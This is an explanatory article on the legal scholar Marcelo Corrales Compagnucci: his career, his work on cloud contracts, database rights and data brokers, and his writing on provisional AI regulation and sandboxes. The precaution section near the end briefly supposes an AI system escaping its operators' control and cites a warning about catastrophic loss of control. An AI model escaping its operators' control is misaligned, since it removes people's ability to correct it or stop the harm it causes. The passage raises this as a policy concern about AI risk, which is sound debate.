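# Marcelo Corrales Compagnucci: career and ideas in technology law

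## Education, research posts and editorial work

Marcelo Corrales Compagnucci is an information technology lawyer who specialises in privacy and data protection. He is an associate professor at the University of Copenhagen's Faculty of Law and associate director of its Center for Advanced Studies in Bioscience Innovation Law (CeBIL). He is also a research affiliate of the Petrie-Flom Center, the health law centre at Harvard Law School. Much of his work concerns who may use data, under what contract and in which country, when the data pass between many parties. He came to the subject through cloud computing and has since turned largely to health care. He usually writes with co-authors, and until 2019 he signed his work Marcelo Corrales, so library catalogues list his work under two names.

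Two EU laws recur in this work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data and when they may transfer it outside the EU. In 2018 it replaced a 1995 directive, which was in force when he did his early research. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. As Corrales Compagnucci, Fenwick and colleagues (2022) explained in *Mapping the Digital Healthcare Revolution*, the European Commission's first draft already sorted uses of AI into prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk categories. High-risk systems would face strict requirements before and after they reached the market.

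### Degrees and posts

The University of Copenhagen lists four degrees for him, omitting his first law degree. He earned master's degrees in law and information technology (June 2006) and European intellectual property law (December 2009) from Stockholm University. He then earned a master's in international economic and business law (September 2014) and a Doctor of Laws degree (15 September 2017) from Kyushu University in Fukuoka, Japan.

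From 2007 to 2018 he was a research associate at the Institute for Legal Informatics of Leibniz Universität Hannover in Germany. The post overlapped with his studies in Japan, where he earned his doctorate at Kyushu. He won a Japanese government scholarship in April 2013, started his master's at Kyushu that September and finished it in September 2014. The next month he received a prize for the most outstanding thesis. His Copenhagen profile lists the prize as the EU Research Award of Excellence.

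In his doctoral thesis, *Big Data, Databases and "Ownership" Rights in the Cloud* (2017), he proposed that brokers and better contracts should settle who controls data in the cloud. Four professors examined it: Toshiyuki Kono, who chaired, Shinto Teramoto and Mark Fenwick, all of Kyushu, and Claudio Lucena of Paraíba State University in Brazil. They raised one concern in their report, that a traditional lawyer might find it somewhat aggressive to borrow so many new findings from other disciplines, but set it aside because they thought the borrowing showed how interdisciplinary the thesis was. Kono, Teramoto and Fenwick have all edited books with Corrales Compagnucci.

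He held research fellowships at Edinburgh's centre for intellectual property and technology law (2009), Max Planck institutes in Hamburg (2015) and Munich (2017), and Academia Sinica in Taiwan (2019). In 2018 he won the Robert Cooter Prize for the best paper in law and economics.

In late 2018 he was professor and director of innovation and research at the Universidad Politécnica y Artística del Paraguay. By November 2019 he was a postdoctoral researcher at CeBIL, whose name then included "Biomedical" instead of "Bioscience". *Mapping the Digital Healthcare Revolution*, a draft from July 2021 or later, lists him as an associate professor. His University of Copenhagen profile gives no starting date for either post there.

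His Harvard affiliation is part of Inter-CeBIL, a programme funded by the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. The grant is worth 50 million Danish kroner, according to the University of Copenhagen's advertisement for a post in biosolutions law, and the partners include Cambridge and Harvard. When the university advertised two postdoctoral positions in the programme, it described the aim as helping to turn health and life science research into practical applications. From February to September 2025, he and Timo Minssen, a CeBIL colleague, edited for *Bill of Health*, the Petrie-Flom Center's blog.

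### The Hannover institute and OPTIMIS

The Hannover institute dates from 1983. *Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Universität Hannover (LUH), Germany*, a partner profile for another EU project, CARISMAND, describes it as the first institute at a German university to specialise in research on information and communication technologies. It had more than 40 staff and worked on about ten European projects, chiefly on data protection, data security and intellectual property. Nikolaus Forgó, a professor of IT law, took over in 2008 and, according to TU Wien's *Nikolaus Forgó* page, stayed until 2017 before moving to the University of Vienna. The institute was also part of L3S, a Hannover research centre focused on computer science, which Forgó directed from 2013.

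OPTIMIS (Optimized Infrastructure Services) is a good example of a lawyer's work in such a project. It ran from June 2010 to May 2013, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *OPTIMIS* page. The IT company Atos coordinated it, and CORDIS's *Atos leads the OPTIMIS project for the optimisation of services in cloud* lists SAP, BT and the universities of Leeds, Umeå and Stuttgart among the partners.

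They set out to build a software toolkit for companies that rent computing power. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists three target scenarios: a firm rents extra capacity only at peak times, spreads its service over several providers, or uses a provider that subcontracts to others. It also lists trust, risk, eco-efficiency and cost as the factors for the toolkit to assess. But when a service moves, its personal data move too, perhaps to another country, and the applicable law may change.

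That difficulty recurs throughout the project's first legal report, the 142-page *Cloud Legal Guidelines* (2010). The applicable national law depended on where the data centres were and where the providers had their registered seats. The "controller", the party legally responsible for personal data, could be a different company in each scenario.

The following year's report, *Cloud Legal Guidelines* (2011), concludes that data protection law still applies to personal data that are encrypted or split up across a distributed file system, because neither measure makes them anonymous. The report also warns that a firm could comply with the 1995 directive and still break the security rules of some member states. It then discusses who owns the new data that a cloud service derives from its customers' data, a question close to the subject of the later thesis.

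By the third report (Chulani, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues, 2012), the work had moved to building legal requirements into the software. Two 2013 papers show how this worked in practice.

In *A Cloud Provider Description Schema for Meeting Legal Requirements* (2013), Kousiouris, Vafiadis and Corrales considered a British provider that wanted to pass work on to a foreign one. The transfer faced few obstacles if the second provider was in the European Economic Area or in a country whose data protection the EU accepted. Otherwise the two providers needed standard contractual clauses or, within one company group, binding corporate rules, and a national data protection authority had to certify these documents. In many countries an employee had to take the text to the authority and perhaps wait days for a decision, which was too slow for software that reassigns work on the fly.

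Their answer was a standard form in XML, a text format that programs can read. Each provider states on the form where its data centres are, which legal documents it has and how strongly it encrypts data. A program then checks the form against the requirements in the customer's service-level agreement (SLA), the contract that sets out what a cloud provider must provide, to determine whether the provider is eligible.

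The check's weak point was that somebody outside the software had to vouch for what a provider wrote about itself. Kousiouris and his co-authors wanted data protection authorities to do this by digitally signing the legal documents, much as certification authorities vouch for websites. They described this as a future step. Without it, the legal part of the check could not run automatically for providers outside the accepted countries.

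The other paper, *Legal Issues in Clouds*, is by Djemame, Barnitzke and colleagues (2013), a team of four computer scientists at Leeds and three Hannover lawyers, including Corrales Compagnucci and Forgó. They treated legal problems as risks, each with a probability and an impact. For unauthorised access to a customer's personal data, for example, the provider lists the possible causes, such as hacking, malware and human error, and estimates how likely each is. It does the same for other hazards to reach an overall probability that it will break the SLA. The impact is harder to put into software because it depends on what the customer uses the service for and needs a detailed legal analysis.

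Article 17 of the 1995 directive directly shaped the inventory. It required protection against destruction, loss, alteration, disclosure and unauthorised access, and the team worked out what each of these demands of a cloud system. For alteration, they even drafted a minimum log entry that a programmer could implement without reading the directive. It records the date and time, user, customer number, application, kind of data, security level and action taken.

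Corrales Compagnucci, Djemame, Forgó and two colleagues had already won a UK e-Science award for best paper in September 2011.

He has since taken part in many EU projects, several of them outside cloud computing. CLASSICA aims to validate AI that classifies cancer during surgery, and MobiSpaces deals with data spaces for greener transport. He sat on the ethics advisory board of TENACITy, a project on using travel intelligence against crime and terrorism.

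### Edited books and their editors

Some of the OPTIMIS engineers also contributed to the first book of the series he has edited with Mark Fenwick. Corrales, Fenwick and Forgó (2017) collected twelve chapters in *New Technology, Big Data and the Law*, on data protection reform in the EU and Japan, internet intermediaries and digital evidence. Corrales wrote one chapter, *Nudging Cloud Providers*, with George Kousiouris, who was first author on the XML paper, and another, *A Brokering Framework for Assessing Legal Risks in Big Data*, with Karim Djemame of Leeds. The printed book came out on 11 September 2017, four days before Corrales received his doctorate. He was then dividing his time between his co-editors' universities, Forgó's in Hannover and Fenwick's in Kyushu, where Fenwick is professor of international business law. Kyushu University's *Mark Fenwick* page lists his main interests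 as corporate crime and business regulation, so technology law is something of a second field for him.

Springer published the book in its series Perspectives in Law, Business and Innovation. The series is edited by Toshiyuki Kono, the professor who chaired Corrales Compagnucci's doctoral examination. Its stated aim is to publish research on innovation and law from a Japanese and Asian perspective, and Kyushu University's *Publications & Conferences* page lists it among the law school's own publications. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists 17 volumes in the series from 2017 to 2025. Corrales Compagnucci co-edited seven of them and wrote an eighth, the book version of his thesis. Kono and an editorial board assess each proposal, but the thesis's publication in the series does not provide a view of it from outside Kyushu.

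Kyushu held a conference on robots, artificial intelligence and the future of law in January 2018. That November the same three editors published *Robotics, AI and the Future of Law* (2018), which includes a chapter by Fenwick, Erik Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci on how to regulate AI. Helena Haapio, a Finnish specialist in contract design, replaced Forgó as an editor for *Legal Tech, Smart Contracts and Blockchain* (2019). Corrales Compagnucci edited *Legal Tech and the New Sharing Economy* (2020) with Forgó, Vermeulen and two of the thesis examiners, Kono and Teramoto.

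*AI in eHealth* (2022) went to Cambridge University Press instead, and for the first time in this series two of the editors came from medicine and public health: Michael Lowery Wilson, an injury epidemiologist at Turku in Finland, and Till Bärnighausen, a professor of global health at Heidelberg. The other three were Corrales Compagnucci, Fenwick and Forgó. Forgó, who had been Corrales Compagnucci's head of institute when they started editing together, was now in Vienna, and he has not edited any of the later volumes in the series. The second of the book's four parts is titled *Trust and Design*. In *AI in Digital Health*, a blog post adapted from the book for Harvard, Corrales Compagnucci and Fenwick (2022) asked how much control patients should have over personal data, and left the question open.

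Timo Minssen first appears in *AI in eHealth* as co-author of a chapter. He and Mateo Aboy first became co-editors on *The Law and Ethics of Data Sharing in Health Sciences* (2024), alongside Fenwick and Kathleen Liddell. Aboy holds his post at Cambridge, though he is often close to the Copenhagen group's work. Fenwick was the only co-editor of *International Transfers of Health Data* (2025), which RePEc lists under 2024, and he and Haapio were both co-editors again on *Generative AI, Contracts, Law and Design* (2025).

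The newest book, *Quantum Technology Governance I*, is an open-access volume that Aboy, Corrales Compagnucci and Minssen (2026) edited for the Kyushu series, without Fenwick. Quantum technologies use effects such as superposition to compute, communicate and measure. The book covers intellectual property, export controls, public international law and cybersecurity law, the last partly because a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. The editors think lawmakers can mostly adapt existing law, through flexible interpretation and evidence-based rules, and they advise against wholesale reform.

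Corrales Compagnucci wrote the introduction to *Quantum Technology Governance* (2026) with his two co-editors, and a chapter on EU cybersecurity regulation with five others. Aboy and Minssen, with others, wrote the chapters on patents and trade secrets. The same three editors have prepared a second volume, *Quantum Technology Governance II*, on frameworks, standards and ethics. His university profile lists it as submitted in May 2026. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online, it will cover responsibility, fundamental rights and high-stakes uses, including those in the life sciences.

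## "Ownership" of data in the cloud

Corrales Compagnucci's longest treatment of data rights is the book *Big Data, Databases and "Ownership" Rights in the Cloud*, which Springer published in November 2019 with a 2020 copyright date. Like his thesis, it starts from the contract that a private customer or small firm accepts when renting storage or computing power. The provider drafts the contract, and the customer clicks to agree, with little room to negotiate. He argued in the thesis that providers often fail to make clear who has rights over the data and databases, and that this uncertainty adds to the cost of each deal and holds back the market.

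The gap matters most for data created after the customer signs the contract. Software can search a customer's records for patterns, and the results may be valuable to both the customer and the provider. In their 2017 chapter, Corrales and Djemame described a loose "global norm" that whoever collects data owns it, but they found no international legal standard behind it. A large company can negotiate a clause on who owns such data, while a small one has to compare the legal terms on each provider's website by hand and choose from fixed packages, usually ranked gold, silver or bronze.

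"Ownership" is in quotation marks because EU law has no general property right in data. The two authors use the word to mean control over who may use the data, who may see them and on what conditions. EU law does have a narrower right in databases, but it fits the cloud badly.

### The database right

Copyright protects only original works. In 1991 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected a claim to copyright in the Van Dale dictionary for lack of originality, and the US Supreme Court did the same for a telephone directory. So publishers could spend heavily on a collection of facts and have no protection against copying. The EU responded in 1996 with a new right based on investment instead of originality. Anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it.

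In *Database Rights in Big Data and the Cloud*, the book's second chapter, Corrales Compagnucci notes that the database right lasts 15 years, but a substantial update can start another 15. A database that its maker keeps updating may therefore never lose protection. He opens the chapter by quoting two American law professors, Jerome Reichman and Pamela Samuelson, who called the right "a monstrous caricature of true intellectual property laws".

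The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the right in four judgments on 9 November 2004. The British Horseracing Board had sued the bookmaker William Hill over lists of runners, and a company called Fixtures Marketing had brought three cases over football fixtures. The court held that only the cost of finding and collecting existing data counts as investment in "obtaining" them. The racing and football organisers had created their data by deciding who would compete and when, so that cost earned them no protection. Goals in a live match happen whether or not anyone records them, and in 2012 an English judge treated data on live football as obtained rather than created.

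Big data can include both recorded facts and newly created data. A sensor in an aircraft engine records a temperature that exists anyway, much as an observer at a match records a goal. But if an analyst combines readings from thousands of engines to predict which part will fail next, the prediction is new, so the cost of producing it may not count towards protection. The raw readings could then be protected for 15 years, while the more valuable prediction has no protection.

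Corrales and Djemame add that the law's drafters had in mind databases with a fixed structure, whereas big data analysis keeps breaking information up and recombining it. The right also covers only makers based in the EU, and few countries elsewhere have anything similar (the authors name Mexico, South Korea and Russia). A cloud provider can copy a database to another continent in moments, and it is unclear whether protection depends on where the database was made or where it is stored. Corrales and Djemame share the critics' worry that the right could keep scientists from using data they need, but they turn to contracts for a remedy rather than calling for its repeal.

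In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the airline objected to a Dutch price-comparison site that took flight data from the airline's website against its terms of use. The Court of Justice held that the guarantees for lawful users in the EU Database Directive limit such terms only if the directive protects the database. Oddly, the owner of an unprotected database therefore has more freedom to restrict its use by contract than the owner of a protected one.

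### Brokers, plans and nudges

The proposal depends on a cloud broker, an intermediary between customers and providers. The broker can act as a mediator, which sends a customer's request to several providers, assesses how likely each is to break its service-level agreement (SLA) and gives the customer a ranked list. The customer then signs with the chosen provider. The broker can instead act as a contractor, which offers the customer its own SLA, takes full responsibility for it and makes separate agreements with the providers.

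Providers tend to be optimistic about their own reliability, so the broker scores them independently on past performance. A provider that failed one time in ten scores nine out of ten. The method doesn't work for new providers, which have no record to score.

Corrales Compagnucci drew on philosophy for the theory behind this. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, describes people as planning agents. Someone who has decided to spend May in Tokyo, for example, does not reconsider every morning. She books a room, and other people can plan around her trip. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro used this account in *Legality* (2011) to argue that laws are themselves plans, which settle in advance questions that people would otherwise have to argue out each time. Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, argued that software also regulates behaviour, because its design determines what users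 can do.

*'Plan-like Architectures' for Mutual Trust in the Cloud* (2016) places Corrales Compagnucci's theory between Shapiro's and Lessig's. In the thesis, he reasoned that a cloud contract is part of the architecture of the web, so the same document can work as a plan and as a technical constraint. The broker, as chief planner, gets the parties to settle who may do what with the data, and the software then enforces what they agreed.

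Bratman's theory gives a good reason to settle rights in derived data before anyone knows what the data are worth. But a lawyer who just wants contracts with fewer gaps could give the same advice without it. The theory also doesn't fit well with how people behave online, since a customer who clicks "accept" without reading the terms has done little planning.

Corrales Compagnucci draws on behavioural economics to address customers' inattention. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied the errors people make when they judge quickly, and Kahneman later distinguished fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein built on this work to propose "nudges", which are changes in how options are presented that steer a choice without removing any option. Corrales Compagnucci wants the broker to design the customer's choices and nudge with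 default terms, warnings and disclosure. For example, a default might keep data in the EU, and a warning might appear when the customer picks a provider elsewhere. A short ranked list may also help. He cites experiments in which people were more likely to buy jam or chocolate when choosing from six options than from 24 or 30.

Corrales Compagnucci and Kousiouris made the same case in their 2017 chapter, in the context of Japan's Personal Information Protection Act. There, too, they looked for a solution outside the statute.

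None of this can happen automatically unless software can read the terms. Corrales Compagnucci therefore extended the XML form from the earlier cloud projects to cover database rights. In the thesis he added on-screen menus for the customer, diagrams of the compliance checks, and pseudo-code (a program outline in near-ordinary language that programmers can turn into working code). *New Template for SLAs* (Corrales Compagnucci, 2020) presents the result as a demonstration that plan-like architectures can work in practice.

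Under the scheme that Corrales Compagnucci set out with Djemame, a customer can keep a database inside the EU and so retain the database right. The customer can also specify who "owns" any derived data, or waive all its rights so that everyone can use the material. They intended the waiver mainly for scientific projects that span many countries.

In *Towards a Legal Risk Assessment*, Corrales Compagnucci (2020) supports these choices with a risk inventory built on the risk software from OPTIMIS. For each asset, such as a database, the inventory lists a weakness and a threat. A grid then turns the likelihood and impact into a rating from low to very high.

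The broker assesses risk before contacting providers, when comparing their offers, and while the service is running. It can use records it already has for the first two assessments, but the third is harder because it needs fresh information and an expert to interpret it.

### A worked example: genetic data from a clinical trial

Corrales and Djemame tested the scheme on a hypothetical clinical trial. A hospital collects genetic data from patients, anonymises them and stores them for future research. Suppose the hospital is in Hamburg and has two university partners. It asks the broker for storage on servers in the EU to keep its database right. It also wants only its own researchers and the two universities to be able to use any new data from the analysis.

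The broker first drops the providers that cannot meet these conditions and sends an SLA request to the remaining three. As in the authors' diagram, providers A and C make offers and B does not. Suppose C is cheaper but would keep a copy in the United States, contrary to what its entry on the broker's list suggested. The software flags the location because the database right does not exist there. The hospital could choose C if it waived the right, but it prefers to keep the right, so the broker contracts with A and the service begins.

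The authors add a text field to the SLA to specify who may use the derived data, because the database's storage location does not determine this. In the Hamburg case, the field might read: "Only the hospital and its two university partners may use data derived from the trial data, and only for research." A separate yes-or-no field records whether the hospital keeps or waives its database right.

The authors rate the lack of a clause on derived data as "possible" in likelihood and "extreme" in impact, which makes it a high risk. They rate a flood or earthquake at the data centre as only a medium risk because it is rare. These ratings are the authors' own, for an invented case, and are not based on a count of real disputes.

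The text field is also the least automatic part of the design. A program can easily check where a server is or whether someone has ticked a box, but it would have much more difficulty determining whether a sentence about "derived data" covers, say, a statistical model trained on the patients' genetic data. A lawyer would probably still need to interpret that clause, which is the one that matters most to the hospital.

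The assumption that the data are fully anonymous is a more serious problem. The authors describe genetic data as unique and able to reveal information about a patient's relatives. They cite advanced encryption as a safeguard, but the OPTIMIS lawyers had already rejected it as a way to make data anonymous. If someone could still identify the patients, the GDPR would apply, and the hospital and its provider could not contract out of the patients' rights.

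### Objections to the scheme

A broker may earn more from one provider than from another, and as a contractor it profits from the difference between what it charges the customer and what it pays the provider. Corrales and Djemame want it to act as a trusted adviser with duties like those of a fiduciary, and they offer the independent reliability score as a safeguard. But the broker runs the scoring, partly on the basis of its own past dealings, so someone would have to check the broker too. Corrales and Djemame acknowledge that a broker cannot remove all uncertainty, and they leave open whether brokers will prove a viable and transparent alternative.

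Corrales Compagnucci accepts the label "soft paternalism" for nudging but argues that a nudge helps people decide without coercing them. Bresciani and Zullo (2025), in *Governing by Nudging*, object that nudges can interfere with people's freedom to exercise their rights and inevitably affect some people more than others. The second objection applies well to the cloud, where a hospital's legal department will probably notice a poor default and change it, but a sole trader may not, even though the scheme is meant mainly for small customers.

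*The Dark Side of Nudging* (2015) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Sunstein's approach is too libertarian. It argues that legal requirements usually work better than nudges and rarely offend anyone's autonomy. On that view, if customers need clear terms on derived data, the law should require providers to offer them. Such a law would also avoid leaving the design of the nudge to a company with a commercial interest.

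A contract also normally binds only the people who agree to it, whereas the database right works against everyone, including a stranger who copies the data without seeing the SLA. Even a clause addressed to users can fail. *Database Rights in Big Data and the Cloud* includes a 2016 case in which Pearson, a publisher of psychological tests, sued the Dutch company Bär Software for taking data from its database, which the user manual prohibited. An Amsterdam appeal court found that Pearson had neither copyright nor a database right, and that the prohibition would not help Pearson even if it were part of the contract. Corrales Compagnucci thought the decision made the protection of databases narrower and more blurred. It also weakens the hope that the freedom recognised in *Ryanair* will let contracts fill the gap.

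It is also debatable whether data should be treated as property at all. Two laboratories can use the same genetic data at once without wearing them out, so the usual reason for excluding others from a field or a car is weaker for data. The waiver partly meets this objection, as does his use of "ownership" to mean control. But if the word means only permission to use and share, a contract could state that permission directly, without implying that one party must own everything.

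### Brokers and the EU Data Act

In 2017 people close to EU cloud policy expected intermediaries to thrive. According to CloudWATCH's *Roadmap to a cloud market structure encouraging transparent cloud pricing*, intermediaries were already pooling the buying power of individual business customers and would next start trading with one another. If they had made it easy to compare and switch providers, the EU would have had less reason to legislate on switching. It did so in the Data Act, which was adopted in December 2023 and has applied since 12 September 2025.

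Under Article 43, the database right no longer applies to data obtained from or generated by the connected products and related services that the Act covers. These products include cars and industrial machines that transmit data about their use. A manufacturer cannot use the right to keep such data from the machine's user, and it no longer matters whether the manufacturer "obtained" or "created" them. The right still applies to other databases.

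The Act also gives cloud customers a right to switch providers. The contract may require at most two months' notice, and from 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for the switch. Unfair terms about data access or use that one business imposes on another are not binding. *The Dark Side of Nudging* favours legal requirements of this kind, and these address some of the take-it-or-leave-it terms that Corrales Compagnucci wanted brokers to negotiate away.

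The switching rules would help the Hamburg hospital a good deal, but they would do little to answer its main question. The Act's rules on access to product data generally exclude information derived from that data through substantial further analysis. They also do not settle who may use new results from a genetic trial, so the hospital would still need a clause in its contract.

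## Regulating AI by experiment

Corrales Compagnucci looked to brokers and contracts, rather than new legislation, to settle who controls data in the cloud. He gives regulators a larger role in AI, but wants few of their decisions to be permanent. *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci, 2018), a chapter in *Robotics, AI and the Future of Law*, proposes "dynamic regulation", in which regulators treat each decision as provisional and revise it as evidence comes in.

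The nine chapters that Corrales and colleagues collected also cover drones, price-fixing by algorithms, automated decisions under the GDPR, and robot lawyers. In the introduction, *The Rise of Robotics & AI*, Corrales Compagnucci, Pagallo and colleagues (2018) call for a more "forward-oriented" approach to regulating these technologies. In *Do We Need New Legal Personhood*, Robert van den Hoven van Genderen (2018) compares robots with people, companies and states to ask whether they need some legal personhood of their own, and suggests that fear of losing control influences the debate. Revolidis and Dahi (2018), however, argue in *The Peculiar Case of the Mushroom Picking Robot* that no special "law of the robot" is needed, because liability law has coped with similar difficulties before. Sara Bensley, a legal technology specialist at the University of Florida, reviewed the book for deMaine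 and Azyndar's column *Keeping Up with New Legal Titles* (2020). She found the philosophical chapters thought-provoking, though they raised "far more questions than answers", and recommended the book to academic libraries. She summarised the chapter on dynamic regulation without judging its argument.

### The case for provisional rules

Fenwick and colleagues distinguish risk, a danger that someone can identify and measure, from "radical uncertainty", in which nobody can even list the possible outcomes. They think AI involves radical uncertainty because the technology changes faster than people can study it, and some systems are already too complex for anyone to understand fully. A regulator therefore cannot write a complete set of rules in advance.

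They then propose rules that regulators test and revise, rejecting both strict control before a product reaches the market and deregulation. Strict control may stifle innovation and drive money and skilled people abroad. Deregulation may harm the public, above all when nobody knows what the effects will be. They borrow the idea of "measured action" from the French sociologist Michel Callon, which means taking a limited step, involving both experts and the public, and leaving room to change course. In their view, regulators should give up "a fixation on finality and legal certainty".

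The first premise is hard to dispute, but the authors dismiss the alternatives too quickly. The liability law that Revolidis and Dahi defend in the same volume lets a firm sell a robot without asking permission but makes the firm pay if the robot hurts someone, so it is neither strict advance control nor deregulation. Provisional rules also make planning harder. A bank that spends three years building a credit-scoring system wants to know that the rules will not change in the second year. The authors reply, following Callon, that people usually overstate the need for finality.

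### How a sandbox works

Their main example is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited space where firms test products under relaxed rules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced one in April 2016 for fintech, new financial technology such as online lending and digital currencies. When designing it, the FCA asked how far it could lower regulatory barriers, what safeguards consumers would need and what EU law required.

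Firms in the sandbox test on real customers within three default limits, which the FCA can change for each firm. A test normally lasts three to six months and should include enough customers to produce statistically useful data. The firm should select them by criteria that suit the product, with protections agreed beforehand. Customers must receive accurate information about the test and any compensation, and the firm must set out at the start which indicators and milestones it will use.

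Suppose a start-up has written software that decides on loan applications. Outside the sandbox, the company might have to meet every rule for lenders before making any loans. Inside, it could lend to 500 informed customers for six months and report the defaults and complaints. The regulator would learn something about the software and whether the ordinary rules make sense for this kind of lender.

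Regulators in Australia, Singapore and Abu Dhabi soon adopted the idea. But experts in banking and finance often told the authors that sandboxes merely advertise a country's openness to innovation. Regulators can usually exempt a firm from a rule anyway, as Australia does with its fintech exemption.

Fenwick and colleagues reply that a sandbox produces evidence. Regulators, firms, investors and consumers all learn how a technology behaves, and the regulator can use the data to reform its rules. This is a good answer, since nobody has to measure anything under a bare exemption. Their claim that sandboxes open technology to democratic supervision is less convincing. Customers learn that they are in a test, but none of the FCA's three defaults gives the public a say in what the rule should be.

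### The study of twelve jurisdictions

A small study of fintech in twelve jurisdictions tested this view. It classed a jurisdiction as reactive if its regulators did nothing or regulated only in fragments. Proactive jurisdictions made fintech a priority, with efforts ranging from consultation papers and conferences, through formal guidance, to sandboxes. The study then compared yearly growth from 2014 to 2016 in the number of fintech companies that received venture capital for the first time.

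Interest in fintech was cooling in many places, but the figure rose in six of the twelve jurisdictions in 2016. Growth appeared to slow in the reactive group and to stay stronger where regulators offered guidance or a sandbox. The paper describes this as preliminary evidence that a proactive approach attracts companies.

The evidence is very thin, with only twelve cases and no reported statistical test. Growth rates also vary widely when the numbers are small. A rise from four newly funded companies to six is 50% growth, while a rise from 200 to 210 is 5%. Sorting the cases into reactive and proactive groups also depends on judgement. The United States appears in both, with its consumer finance bureau's partial exemptions classed as reactive and a banking regulator's plan for a national fintech charter classed as proactive. The FCA announced its sandbox only in April 2016, so the data can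 reflect at most about nine months of it.

Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause. A government with a booming fintech sector has more reason to create a sandbox, and a financial centre such as Singapore attracts investors for many reasons besides its sandbox.

The larger problem is that the study measures investment but not safety. A country could attract investment by dropping protections that consumers need, and this would count as a success. The study also doesn't cover rules for AI, since it looks at fintech companies in general, and a digital payments firm may use little AI or none.

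Later figures from the FCA's sandbox look more impressive. Firms that completed testing successfully received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025), and the sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. But the FCA chose which firms to admit, and the investment figure covers only those that succeeded, so they may well have been better firms from the start.

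### Start-ups and established firms

The chapter's second strategy is to bring AI start-ups together with established corporations. Governments that want their own Silicon Valley have mostly tried to increase the supply of venture capital. Fenwick and colleagues think these governments have neglected large companies, which have money, expertise and international distribution but are often too hierarchical to innovate well by themselves.

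A corporation can run an accelerator, a programme that gives young firms advice and contacts. The authors prefer programmes in which the corporation takes no shares, as in Microsoft's. Founders then have less reason to fear that the corporation will take their technology, or that other investors will see its decision not to invest again as a bad sign. The authors also cite COSTA, a government-supported Dutch scheme that attracted Philips, KLM, Unilever and AkzoNobel.

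The two strategies are meant to reinforce each other, because good regulation attracts investment and investment strengthens the local network of firms. Yet the paper also reports that only 46% of recently acquired AI companies had received venture capital, and concludes that venture capital may not be what most places lack. This conclusion is in tension with the paper's use of venture capital to judge regulation.

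### Four types of AI

The authors sort AI into four types. The first does a single task, such as reviewing loan agreements or playing chess. The second has enough memory to act in a particular setting, and their examples are self-driving cars and chatbots. The third can understand thoughts and emotions, and their example is SoftBank's robot Pepper. The fourth is the self-aware, superintelligent machine seen in films.

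They chose this broad definition so that nobody would wait for the fourth type before acting. They thought the "singularity", when AI surpasses human abilities, was "some decades away", but simpler systems were already disrupting finance and medicine.

By late 2026 the scheme no longer sorts AI very well. One language model can review a contract, keep track of a long project, respond to a user's mood and work for hours on software with little supervision. The best models outperform nearly all specialists in parts of mathematics, though they are weaker at open-ended research. The fourth type also combines superhuman ability with consciousness, but a system could have the first without the second, and it would not need feelings to do serious damage.

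So "some decades" now looks like a poor planning assumption. The chapter also states that "transformative change will come much sooner than expected", which now looks more accurate. It predicts that uncertainty will grow as the singularity approaches, but does not discuss how to keep such a system under control.

### The case for precaution

The authors think regulators too often define success as avoiding catastrophe, and so become overly cautious. They illustrate this by quoting Noah Sachs, an American law professor, on the strong precautionary principle, under which anyone proposing a risky activity must prove to a government gatekeeper that it is safe before it begins. Sachs, however, was defending the principle, in an article titled *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from its Critics*.

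A defender of precaution could reply that if nobody can list the possible outcomes, as the paper assumes, nobody can promise that the worst will be small or reversible. Provisional rules work when people can see a mistake and correct it. If lending software turns down the wrong applicants, the regulator can stop it and the firm can pay compensation. If an AI system helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, or escapes its operators' control, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. It also seems fair to put the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the system best and profits from it, while many of the people at risk never agreed to take part.

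Small trials are also bad at finding rare harms. If 1,000 customers use a product and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. Among ten million users, that would be about 30,000 people. A six-month test will also miss any harm that takes a year to appear.

These worries are no longer only about the distant future. *Testbed Europe* (2026), published on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, cites a warning from OpenAI board member Paul Christiano that the company was not on track to reduce the risk of a "catastrophic" loss of control to an acceptable level.

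Caution also harms people, because delaying a useful product leaves them with whatever they had before. Fenwick and colleagues are right that regulators tend to overlook this. Their argument is strongest for products whose failures are visible, local and reversible, such as most fintech products. It is much weaker for the most capable AI systems, and they don't distinguish between the two.

### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

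The EU has since written sandboxes into its main AI law. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that sandboxes are well established in fintech but the Act uses them in a new setting, with a much broader range of risks. Each member state must set up at least one or join with others to do so. A firm can develop, train and test an AI system in a sandbox for a limited time, under a plan and a public authority's supervision.

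Fenwick and colleagues describe a sandbox as a space where existing rules do not apply, but the EU version mainly helps firms comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, a firm that follows the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines and can use its records from the sandbox as evidence of compliance. It remains liable for any damage to others. One of the EU sandbox's stated aims is legal certainty, which regulators should worry about less, according to the 2018 chapter.

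Progress has been slow. In May, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed to postpone the original deadline of 2 August 2026 by a year. At that point, Spain was the only one of the 27 member states with an operational sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Some counts add Denmark, but *Unlocking innovation AI regulatory sandboxes across the EU* describes the Danish scheme as focused on data protection, with AI Act compliance still to come.

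Spain offers some support for the authors' claim that sandboxes produce knowledge. Marcelin (2026) recounts in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and that by December the experience had enabled the Spanish authority to publish guidelines for other firms. Marcelin also warns that developers may choose whichever country has the least stringent sandbox. The 2018 chapter presents competition between jurisdictions as an opportunity, because a sandbox could give a region an advantage as a centre for AI, but within the EU the same competition could weaken enforcement.

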